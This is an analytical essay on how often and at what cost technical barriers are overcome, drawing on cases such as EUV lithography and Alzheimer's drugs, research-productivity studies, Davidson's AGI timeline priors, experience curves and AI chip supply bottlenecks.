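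IBM's decision looks reasonable, although its engineers never showed that the barrier couldn't be removed. The reward for removing it had fallen because the existing technology improved faster than IBM had expected. The silicon circuits that beat Josephson junctions became too hot about a decade later, and the industry moved to a cooler kind of silicon transistor. When that kind also overheated, around 2004, no superconducting computer was ready to replace it.

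### Alzheimer's drugs

About 7 million Americans have dementia caused by Alzheimer's disease. Lecanemab, one of the newest drugs, launched in the United States at $26,500 a year, so a drug that sold to a million patients at that price would bring in $26.5 billion a year. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues estimated that private companies spent $42.5 billion on clinical trials and related development of Alzheimer's treatments between 1995 and 2021.

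In *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (2014), Cummings, Travis Morstorf and Kate Zhong counted 244 compounds in Alzheimer's trials between 2002 and 2012. Regulators approved one of them, memantine, which eases symptoms for a time but doesn't slow the underlying disease. The failure rate was 99.6%, compared with roughly 90% for drugs that enter human trials across all of medicine.

Nobody knows for certain what causes most cases of Alzheimer's. The leading theory since the early 1990s has been that the disease begins with amyloid, a protein fragment that forms clumps in the brain. Some families with inherited early Alzheimer's carry mutations that increase amyloid, which is strong evidence that it matters. But many old people have amyloid clumps and no dementia. Another protein, tau, forms tangles that match memory loss more closely, and inflammation may also contribute. A company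 can therefore spend a billion dollars on a drug that does what its chemists intended and still fail to help patients, because it chose the wrong target or treated them too late.

Many Alzheimer's drugs that targeted amyloid failed to help patients. In 2010, Eli Lilly stopped trials of semagacestat, which blocked an enzyme that helps produce amyloid, because patients who took it got worse faster than those on a placebo. Several antibodies against amyloid failed over the next decade. The FDA approved one, aducanumab, in 2021 because it removed amyloid, although only one of its two large trials had suggested a benefit to patients. Its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024.

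Two later antibodies had clearer results. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reported a trial with 1,795 people in the early stages. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, those who took the drug for 18 months declined by 1.21 points and those on a placebo by 1.66, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. If the decline was steady, the drug delayed it by about five months over that period. Donanemab slowed decline on the same scale by 29% in a separate trial. Both can cause swelling in the brain, which scans detected in 13% of people on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab.

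Some neurologists think a doctor wouldn't notice a difference of less than about one point in an individual patient. Supporters reply that the benefit may grow with longer treatment or an earlier start. Either way, the drugs removed most of the amyloid and patients still declined. Companies had overcome the barrier they could measure, but amyloid was at most part of what prevented a cure. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, its very successful drug for diabetes and obesity, had also failed to slow Alzheimer's in two trials with about 3,800 people.

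### Comparing the five

| Case | Kind of barrier | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Mostly engineering work after the 1980s | €6 billion by ASML alone | In volume production in 2019, 15 years after the first target |
| Driverless cars | Missing knowledge, then engineering work | About $100 billion by 2022 | Commercial service in mapped areas |
| Clock speed | Physical limit for silicon in ordinary use | Not separately known | Cores added instead |
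| Josephson computer | Missing knowledge of how to build the memory | About $250 million | Abandoned in 1983 |
| Alzheimer's drugs | Missing knowledge of the disease | $42.5 billion by 2021 | Decline slowed by just over a quarter |

The amount spent is a poor guide to the result. Alzheimer's research cost several times what ASML spent on EUV but made less progress toward its goal. One likely reason is that its feedback was slower and less reliable. Engineers working on an EUV light source can measure its power the same day, and 100 watts is closer to the target than 30. An Alzheimer's trial takes 18 months or more to produce one result, and the measure companies can check sooner, the amount of amyloid, turned out to predict patients' health poorly.

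Feedback also affects how strongly a long failure suggests that a barrier can't be removed. The earlier calculation, in which twenty years without success cut the chance that a barrier is removable from 80% to 35%, would have been too pessimistic about EUV in the mid-2000s, because it counts only complete success. Researchers already had working prototypes and knew which problems remained. But a working prototype isn't enough to show that the full-scale product will succeed. IBM's small Josephson test system ran close to its target speed, and cellulosic ethanol worked in small plants. In both cases, the remaining problem was with something that the full-scale product needed and the small one didn't.

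The potential reward also changed during development. Better deep ultraviolet printing made EUV less urgent, and faster silicon chips left the Josephson computer with little advantage. EUV survived partly because it had several funders. Intel stepped in when the Department of Energy stopped paying, and customers invested when ASML ran short of cash. IBM paid about three-quarters of the cost of its Josephson programme, so it could end the programme on its own.

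The barriers in the table are easier to classify now than they were at the time. In 2000, Intel treated raising clock speeds as an engineering task, while in 2005 experienced researchers considered EUV hopeless. In 1984, shortly after IBM ended the programme that Matisoo began, Seitz and Matisoo wrote that physical limits might let engineers make silicon transistors ten times smaller, but probably not a hundred times smaller. The switching parts of today's most advanced transistors are about a hundredth as long as they were in 1984.

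## Success rates and research costs across many technologies

A few researchers have tried to find out how often technical barriers are overcome, and at what cost, by applying one measure to many technologies and calculating averages. Their samples are less biased than a list of famous inventions, but most leave out technologies that never worked.

### What steady progress costs

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a constant rate. They define research productivity as

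research productivity = growth rate of performance / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of university graduates. This measure includes spending on equipment and gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as firms pay them less.

Moore's law is their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Meanwhile the effective number of researchers working on chips rose more than 18-fold. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971, an average decline of 6.8% a year.

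Research productivity fell in almost every area they studied. The table gives further results from their 2017 working paper of the same title. The crop figures cover only research on better seeds.

| What improved | Period | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
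| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Cotton provides a rare exception. If one also counts research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity for cotton rose slightly.

For drugs, Bloom and colleagues counted approvals of new active ingredients rather than percentage growth, because the yearly number had shown little trend. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, looked further back and found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's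 law spelled backwards. One of their explanations is that a new drug has to improve on all the old ones, many of which are now cheap generics, so each decade's successes make the next decade's task harder even if the science is no more difficult.

Counting approvals gives every drug equal weight, so Bloom and colleagues also compared research with years of life saved. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one year. Research productivity had been rising until the mid-1980s, however, so it doesn't always decline.

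### When research effort stops growing

The chip industry kept Moore's law going by paying for ever more research. Its incentives worked, and customers got the doublings they expected, but each doubling took more effort than the last. An industry can continue this way only while its research effort can grow. A field that employs 1% of all researchers and needs 6.8% more every year will need every researcher in the world after about 70 years, unless the total number of researchers grows too.

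A short calculation shows what would happen if the effort stopped growing. Suppose progress gets harder as chips improve, so that

g = k·S / A^φ

where g is the yearly growth rate of the number of transistors per chip, A is that number, S is research effort and k is a constant. For growth to stay at 35% while effort rises by 6.8% a year, φ must be 6.8/35, or about 0.19. If S then stays fixed, the growth rate after t years is

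g(t) = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068·t)

Growth falls to about 21% a year after ten years and 15% after twenty, so the doubling time lengthens from two years to 3.3 and then 4.7. If research productivity kept falling by 6.8% a year regardless of the pace of progress, growth would slow more, to about 18% after ten years and 9% after twenty.

### Objections to the measure

The result depends largely on what counts as constant progress. By the working paper's standard, going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 is the same achievement as going from one billion to two billion. *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper from Equitable Growth, accepts that progress is getting harder by this standard but questions why it should be the benchmark. Measured instead by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose well over 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014.

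Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Percentage growth is still the more useful measure for anyone who wants to cut costs, because doubling a computer's efficiency halves the cost of the same work, however efficient the computer was before.

Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the number of new ideas. If 18 times as many researchers amount to only √18, or about 4.2, times as much effective research, research productivity in chips fell 4.2-fold rather than 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues reply that even an adjustment this extreme leaves a clear decline. Duplication still matters for forecasts, because any part of the decline it causes would stop growing once the number of researchers levelled off.

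It is also hard to say which research to count. The 18-fold figure comes from 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. When Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, the decline shrinks to 8-fold. Counting only Intel raises it to 347-fold, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. Missing records of early research would also exaggerate the decline, so Bloom and colleagues included firms that have since disappeared.

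Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen even more across the whole economy than in chips. The economy-wide figures include new industries, so starting new technologies, much as electric power followed steam, hasn't let the economy as a whole escape diminishing returns. A new approach could still revive progress in one particular field.

### Estimating the yearly chance of success

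To forecast a technology that nobody has yet built, a forecaster needs the success rate, because research productivity describes only technologies that are already improving. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) proposes a way to estimate that rate from past research. It applies the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. The method would work for any distant goal that a serious research field is pursuing.

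Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events about which one knows almost nothing. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under this rule, the founders of AI research in 1956 would have had to expect a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, 1/N, which he estimates from comparable efforts.

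He treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. Every failed year is evidence that the chance is low. In the version he prefers, the chance for the next year after n years of failure is

1 / (N + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the first t years is

t / (N + t − 1)

If the first-year chance is 1/100, it falls to 1/150 after 50 years of failure and to 1/200 after 100. A forecaster who is more certain of the original estimate should lower it less, and Davidson includes a setting for this. With his most confident setting, 100 years of failure reduce the chance only to 1/110.

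To choose N, Davidson looked at four reference classes, meaning groups of past efforts that resemble the one in question.

| Reference class | Implied first-year chance | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on cautious assumptions, 1/50 on optimistic ones | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
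| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of about 1/300. The chance of success within a century of sustained effort is 9% at the low end, 25% at the best guess and 50% at the high end. His range is far below the 5% and 10% a year used earlier to illustrate the model of the success rate, but it is for exceptionally ambitious goals, and most barriers that an industry faces are smaller.

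The most relevant class has the weakest data. Davidson's supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists successes such as the atomic bomb, antibiotics and the discovery of how DNA carries genetic information. The listed successes took 78 years on average, but the list contains no failures, a bias Davidson admits. He divides the optimistic rate by three or more to allow for this bias and for the difficulty of AGI. Dividing by three would be roughly right if the list omitted two equally long failures for every success, but nobody has counted the failures.

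Several entries also don't measure how long it took to remove a barrier. The steam entry runs from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of American power. The computing entry runs from the first general-purpose digital computer to the point when the internet had three billion users. Both machines already worked at the start, so these periods mostly measure improvement and spread. The original inventions may have taken less time or much more.

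Critics have focused on the choice of classes. Epoch AI calls it subjective and says it makes a very large difference to the result. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, which would give far lower rates. Davidson explains in a shorter account, published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned the work, that he deliberately included some classes that suggest high chances and some that suggest low ones. This guards against choosing only convenient classes, but the average still depends on which classes a forecaster thinks of. He accepts that a reasonable person could reach a number at least three times higher or lower.

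A reader of the same explanation on the discussion forum LessWrong called the idea of a "first trial" meaningless, arguing that research doesn't consist of separate attempts with fixed odds. Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way of spreading probability over time. When he instead modelled a project as a sequence of steps, the yearly chance of success started much lower, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the chance in his original model.

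He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on the problem. A field that doubles its accumulated research then gets about 70 more trials, whether it started with a hundred years of work or a million. Each trial takes more work than the last, so this definition builds in diminishing returns of the kind Bloom and colleagues found.

Davidson's combined estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He deliberately left out evidence of how close researchers seemed to be, so the figure was only a starting point. The method is most useful at the beginning of a long project, when there is little other evidence. The developers of EUV lithography, for example, could measure their light source getting brighter every year, which is better evidence than a reference class.

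### How often technologies leap ahead

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether well-funded fields ever advance in sudden jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in nearly forty historical trends, including the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of explosives. Katja Grace summarised the results in *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020).

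The group measured each advance in years of progress at the previous rate, and counted anything above ten years as a jump. For example, the record span for suspension bridges grew from 486 metres in 1883 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 1.7 metres a year. Two years later the George Washington Bridge in New York reached 1,067 metres. At the old rate, the extra 503 metres would have taken almost 300 years.

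AI Impacts found ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's progress at the earlier rate, and another 53 with smaller or less certain jumps. About half of the trends contained at least one jump of some size. But the group had looked for trends where people suspected a jump, so this proportion overstates how common jumps are. Even in this sample, each trend averaged only about one large, clear jump per thousand years.

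High spending did come before several of the ten. The United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb, and its first intercontinental missile also came from a huge military programme. The steamship Great Eastern, far larger than any earlier ship, ruined the company that built it. It later laid the 1866 transatlantic telegraph cable, also on the list. Most of these were enormous projects funded by a single sponsor rather than by many competing companies.

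The clearest exception is high-temperature superconductivity. Between 1911 and 1973, physicists raised the highest known superconducting temperature from 4 to 23 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, two researchers at an IBM laboratory in Zurich found a ceramic that superconducted at about 35 degrees, and early in 1987 two American university groups found one that worked at 93. None of this required a large budget. The ceramics were the kind of advance Yudkowsky had in mind, since most of the field had been working on metals.

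AI Impacts collected figures on performance, not research spending, so nobody can use its list to calculate whether performance jumps more often in expensive fields than in cheap ones. That calculation would also require a count of the giant projects that produced no jump. A jump in performance doesn't necessarily lower costs, either. Nuclear explosives increased explosive power per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they initially gave more explosive power per dollar.

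### How fast costs fall with production

Most commercial barriers concern cost, and costs usually fall gradually. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this percentage the experience rate. If the first unit costs C₁ and the experience rate is r, the cost after total production has doubled d times is

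C = C₁ · (1 − r)^d

Solar panels are the most famous example. Their inflation-adjusted price fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while total capacity doubled about 21 times. The price fell by an average of about 24% with each doubling.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies. Wright's formula, which predicts cost from cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, but assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows by a roughly steady percentage too, so it is uncertain how much of the fall in costs comes from production and how much from research that would have happened anyway. Cost histories also exist only for products that were made and sold, so they can't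 show how many technologies never reached that stage.

In a study that MIT Technology Review covered in April 2026, Tang and colleagues estimated how fast the cost of fusion power plants would fall if companies began to build them. No commercial plants exist to measure, so they looked at which features of other technologies go with fast or slow cost reductions. Fusion plants would be very large and extremely complex, and builders would have to adapt them somewhat to each site. Technologies with these features have had experience rates of 2–8%, compared with the 8–20% that earlier projections had assumed for fusion.

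The difference is easy to underestimate, because it compounds.

| Experience rate | Cost after ten doublings, as a share of the original | Growth in total production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 21 billion-fold |
| 8% | 43% | 320-fold |
| 20% | 11% | 9-fold |
| 24%, as for solar panels | 6% | 6-fold |

Suppose companies have built ten fusion plants, and each doubling of the total cuts the cost per plant by a fixed percentage. At 20%, they could halve the cost by the time they had built about 86 plants. At 8%, they would need roughly 3,200, several times the number of nuclear power reactors now operating. At 2%, they could never build enough. Solar manufacturers had an advantage because panels are small and standard, so they could make millions, try a change on the production line and see the result within weeks.

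Lingxi Tang, the study's first author, says it is the first to give an evidence-backed range for fusion, according to IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*. However, the range is inferred from other technologies, and a smaller or simpler design might do better. Tang and colleagues urge researchers to explore such designs.

Investors have put large sums into fusion, and MIT News' *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026) describes the physical process as proven and the economics as the next question. If Tang and colleagues are right, experience will do little to lower the cost of a design that starts out expensive, so most of the savings have to come before the first plant opens. Solar panels and batteries will also continue to get cheaper, lowering the price that fusion has to beat.

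## Progress and remaining barriers in AI hardware

An AI chip is a processor that does very many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work of training or running a model. These chips have a long sales record, and the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54–62% of spending at leading AI companies.

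### Which trends sped up

Chip sales surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Inflation-adjusted sales of 24 chips totaled $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, according to quarterly sales and price data from Epoch AI. If a larger reward quickly speeds up technical progress, the chips should have started to improve faster.

The table converts doubling times into yearly growth. The recent figures for calculations per dollar and for chips sold come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the other recent figures come from separate Epoch AI publications.

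| Measure | Earlier growth | Recent growth | Faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar | About 32% a year since the early 2010s | 49% a year, 2023–2025 | Not clearly |
| Calculations per watt | About 40% a year up to 2024 | About 40% a year | No |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 6-fold in 2023 | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Surged, then slowed |
| Total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped | No figure | 4.1-fold a year since 2022 | Unknown |
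| Computing power of the largest site | 2.5-fold a year | 3.3-fold a year since August 2024 | Somewhat |

Epoch AI measured the two growth rates for calculations per dollar in different ways, so comparing two Nvidia chips is fairer. The GB300 of 2025 does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which is also an increase of 49% a year. So the boom doesn't seem to have raised the long-run rate.

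Performance per dollar of AI chips grew by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while quarterly spending on them rose sevenfold. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A new chip takes years to design, so Nvidia probably began work on Blackwell before the spending boom, and many of the designs funded by the boom have probably yet to reach the market.

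Part of a chip's price is profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google gets its own chips at close to production cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay its profit margin. A large cloud company can therefore cut its costs by designing its own chip, even if that chip is no better than Nvidia's.

Energy efficiency has kept to its old pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave the same rate that Epoch AI still gave in November 2026. (The later page also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year.)

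The money clearly bought more chips in bigger clusters. In September 2024, the largest AI site had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the start of the boom. By November 2026, the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest site doubles every seven months, whereas it had earlier reported nine months for leading AI supercomputers. The record for electric power at one site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The seven-month and ten-month doubling times together imply that computing power per watt grows by about 43% a year, which fits the efficiency trend.

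Memory has improved more slowly than calculation. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory, so its speed often depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second. According to Nvidia's specifications, memory bandwidth rose 11-fold between the P100 and the GB300, from about 0.73 to 8 terabytes a second, while calculation speed rose about 200-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips grew 4.1-fold a year, but most of that growth came from shipping more chips.

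Designers are now giving memory more attention. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while calculation speed alone grew 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

### Smaller numbers

One way around the memory wall is to store each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four reduces the number of different values that can be represented from 65,536 to 16. Neural networks tolerate such rough numbers because each output is the sum of thousands of products, so many of the rounding errors cancel out.

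In Nvidia's four-bit format, a number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. The chip multiplies each block of 16 numbers by a shared scale. If the scale is 0.02, the chip stores a weight of 0.055 as 3 and reads it back as 0.06. The scale takes eight bits, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average.

A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. At four bits per weight, it takes up 200 gigabytes, or 225 with the scale factors. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the 16-bit model needs three chips and the four-bit model fits on one.

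The single chip is slightly faster. Three chips that each read 8 terabytes a second need 33 milliseconds to read 800 gigabytes, while one chip needs 28 milliseconds to read 225 gigabytes. These figures assume the model uses every weight for every token, and they ignore the memory the conversation takes up.

Halving the number of bits used to store each number also roughly doubles how many calculations a chip can do per second. Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year excludes this gain because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. If a four-bit calculation is counted as equal to a 16-bit one, the GB300 is 148 times as cost-effective as the P100 rather than 37 times, and the growth rate rises to 74% a year. Buyers whose models work equally well at four bits do get the larger improvement, but they can switch to four bits only once.

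For some years, nearly all the progress came from using lower-precision numbers, which take fewer bits. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 did only 5% more 32-bit calculations per dollar than its V100 of 2017. But lower precision had enabled Nvidia's newest processors to train models two to three times as fast as those of 2017.

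Lohn and Musser thought that using fewer bits for each number was quickly reaching its practical limits. The industry has since gone from 16 bits to eight or four, so they were early by at least one halving. Epoch AI now sees little or no room for further reductions. Four bits can be halved only twice before each number is a single bit.

### Shortages of capacity

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. HBM consists of stacked memory chips with very wide data paths (SemiAnalysis, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). Packaging joins the memory and the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

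Packaging was the bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025 and the shortage eased, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became the bottleneck. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from half at the start of 2024.

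Processors have been less of a problem than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because AI companies could outbid other buyers for them. The four leading American chip designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor capacity in 2024 and 2025, and makers of phones and personal computers used much of the rest. But those four companies used nearly all the HBM, so higher bids could only move it from one AI company to another, and increasing the supply required new factories.

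SK Hynix expects the memory chip shortage to be long. In March 2026, Chey Tae-won, chairman of its parent group, said that securing more silicon wafers takes at least four to five years. He also expected supply to fall more than 20% short of demand through 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns* (2026). In June, he said that SK Hynix would double its wafer capacity within five years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to double wafer production within five years, chief says* (2026). SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history.

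SK Hynix has an interest in predicting a shortage. Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026) reports that Kwak made his forecast just as the company raised $26.5 billion by listing its shares in the United States. But the company's building plans are consistent with the forecast, since doubling capacity in five years means growth of 15% a year. Better designs will get more out of each wafer, but the total bandwidth of AI chips has been growing fourfold.

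Memory makers also have a good reason not to build faster. Past booms ended in gluts and falling prices, so a new factory could open just as profits disappear. Major customers have reportedly offered to share this risk by paying for new SK Hynix production lines and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines they need, much as chipmakers once helped finance ASML. *There Are No Signs of a Memory Downturn* (Lee, 2026) reports that Kwak now thinks a sharp glut is less likely than in the past.

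The next table shows how long a company typically waits for different kinds of capacity. All the figures except the memory factory's are estimates from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

| Capacity | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips from existing factories | About half a year |
| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| More machines in an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
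| Very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| New memory factory | At least 3 years, according to Chey |
| New factory for the most advanced processors | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to these waits. It predicted that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend at the time implied. So far, construction has gone faster than Epoch AI assumed. It expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but now forecasts that the site will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

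People disagree more about whether electric power is a bottleneck. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names energy as one of the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. Developers can wait years for gas turbines, grid connections and power plants. But Epoch AI has argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

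Companies can work around a shortage of grid power more easily than a shortage of memory chips, partly because electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs. A 1,000-watt chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about 22,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1,750 at eight cents each. Paying double for power would add $1,750 a year to the cost of running a chip that may have cost $34,000, whereas leaving that chip idle for one year of its five-year life would lose the owner $6,800. Companies can therefore afford expensive substitutes for a grid connection, such as the gas turbines that xAI installed beside its first Colossus data centre. They have no comparable substitute for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) concludes that chip production now limits how fast they can build.

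### Other ways to calculate

Several technologies could in principle avoid the memory wall or use much less energy, but they would replace the digital chip rather than improve it.

Analog in-memory computing does a neural network's calculations inside the memory that stores its weights, so the weights never have to move. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, G, which is how easily current flows through the cell. A voltage V on the cell produces a current G × V, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire to give the sum of products the network needs. But the cells are noisy, their values drift, and converting the results back into digital form takes energy. Mythic, an American start-up, launched such a chip in 2021 for devices like cameras and drones. The company ran out of money the following year, and investors later revived it.

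Photonic computing represents numbers as the brightness or phase of light. When beams pass through tiny optical circuits and combine, they carry out many multiplications at once and produce little heat. But light is hard to store, so these systems still have to convert data between light and electricity. The German company Q.ANT installed a photonic processor at a supercomputing centre near Munich in 2025. Light is already widely used commercially to carry data between chips and servers, which is a different task from calculating.

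Neuromorphic chips imitate the way brain cells signal. Their artificial neurons send a brief pulse only when their input passes a threshold, and inactive parts of the chip use very little power. This suits a sensor that waits for a rare sound, and BrainChip sells small neuromorphic designs for such sensors. Today's large models would probably gain less, because they keep most of a chip busy with dense arithmetic and developers train them in ways that fit ordinary processors. Intel's larger neuromorphic systems are for research.

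None of these approaches has made a visible difference to AI data centres. All 24 chips in Epoch AI's price data are ordinary digital designs, and so are the chips it lists as missing from the data. PatSnap, a patent-analysis company, estimates that photonic and neuromorphic approaches are at least five years away.

Like IBM's Josephson computer, these technologies compete with an established technology that keeps improving. If digital chips keep becoming 49% more cost-effective each year, a rival that takes four years to develop must be almost five times as cost-effective as today's chips to match those on sale when it arrives. It also needs new software and factories, while both already exist for Nvidia's chips.

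### A forecast from January 2022

*AI and Compute*, by Lohn and Musser, argued that growth in AI compute would soon slow for three reasons: the cost of training, the limited supply of chips, and the difficulty of passing data between thousands of processors. The forecast is a useful test of claims about bottlenecks because it gave dates and figures as well as reasons.

"AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?" (2022) started from OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown 11.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, a training run at 2021 cloud prices would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021, about $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than US GDP by 2026. The report concluded that the trend would break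 within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

Training compute for leading language models has grown more slowly since 2020 than the earlier trend. It has grown fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. The earlier trend would have produced an increase of more than a millionfold over the same period.

Their broader conclusion was mistaken. They expected AI research to turn partly away from "the dominant strategy of the past decade—more compute" and advised governments to focus on attracting researchers rather than outspending rivals. Developers did become more efficient, but they also kept increasing compute very rapidly.

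AI companies overcame the cost barrier by spending more. The cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year, so cheaper computation accounts for a factor of only about 1.4 in the yearly growth of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on training one model as was spent on the search for the Higgs boson. Anthropic now spends that much about every four months on all its computing, including serving customers.

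The supply of chips is still a problem. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received 35 million AI processors a year, and calculated that by the end of 2025 a single model on the old trend would need all of them for three years. The five largest designers had shipped only about 20 million AI chips in total by then, although the newer ones were far more powerful. The four leading American designers increased their spending on AI chip components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. This spending paid for a lot of growth, but memory is scarcer than ever, and growth in the computing power of new chips has slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year.

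Lohn and Musser thought moving data between processors was arguably the main obstacle, and some experts they cited doubted that developers could spread training over many more chips. The largest model they described, from 2021, used 4,480 processors. xAI later built a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3. Faster connections helped, such as Nvidia's own links between H100s, which carry roughly seven times as much data as the standard connection, according to the electronics site ALLPCB. Engineers also learned to divide models so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. This was mostly engineering work with quick feedback, since a team can see within minutes how long its chips are idle.

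In a later paper, CSET again saw initial signs that compute growth for the largest models was slowing. Estimates of this growth depend partly on which models are counted as leading. Using a new definition, Epoch AI found noticeably faster growth than under its old one.

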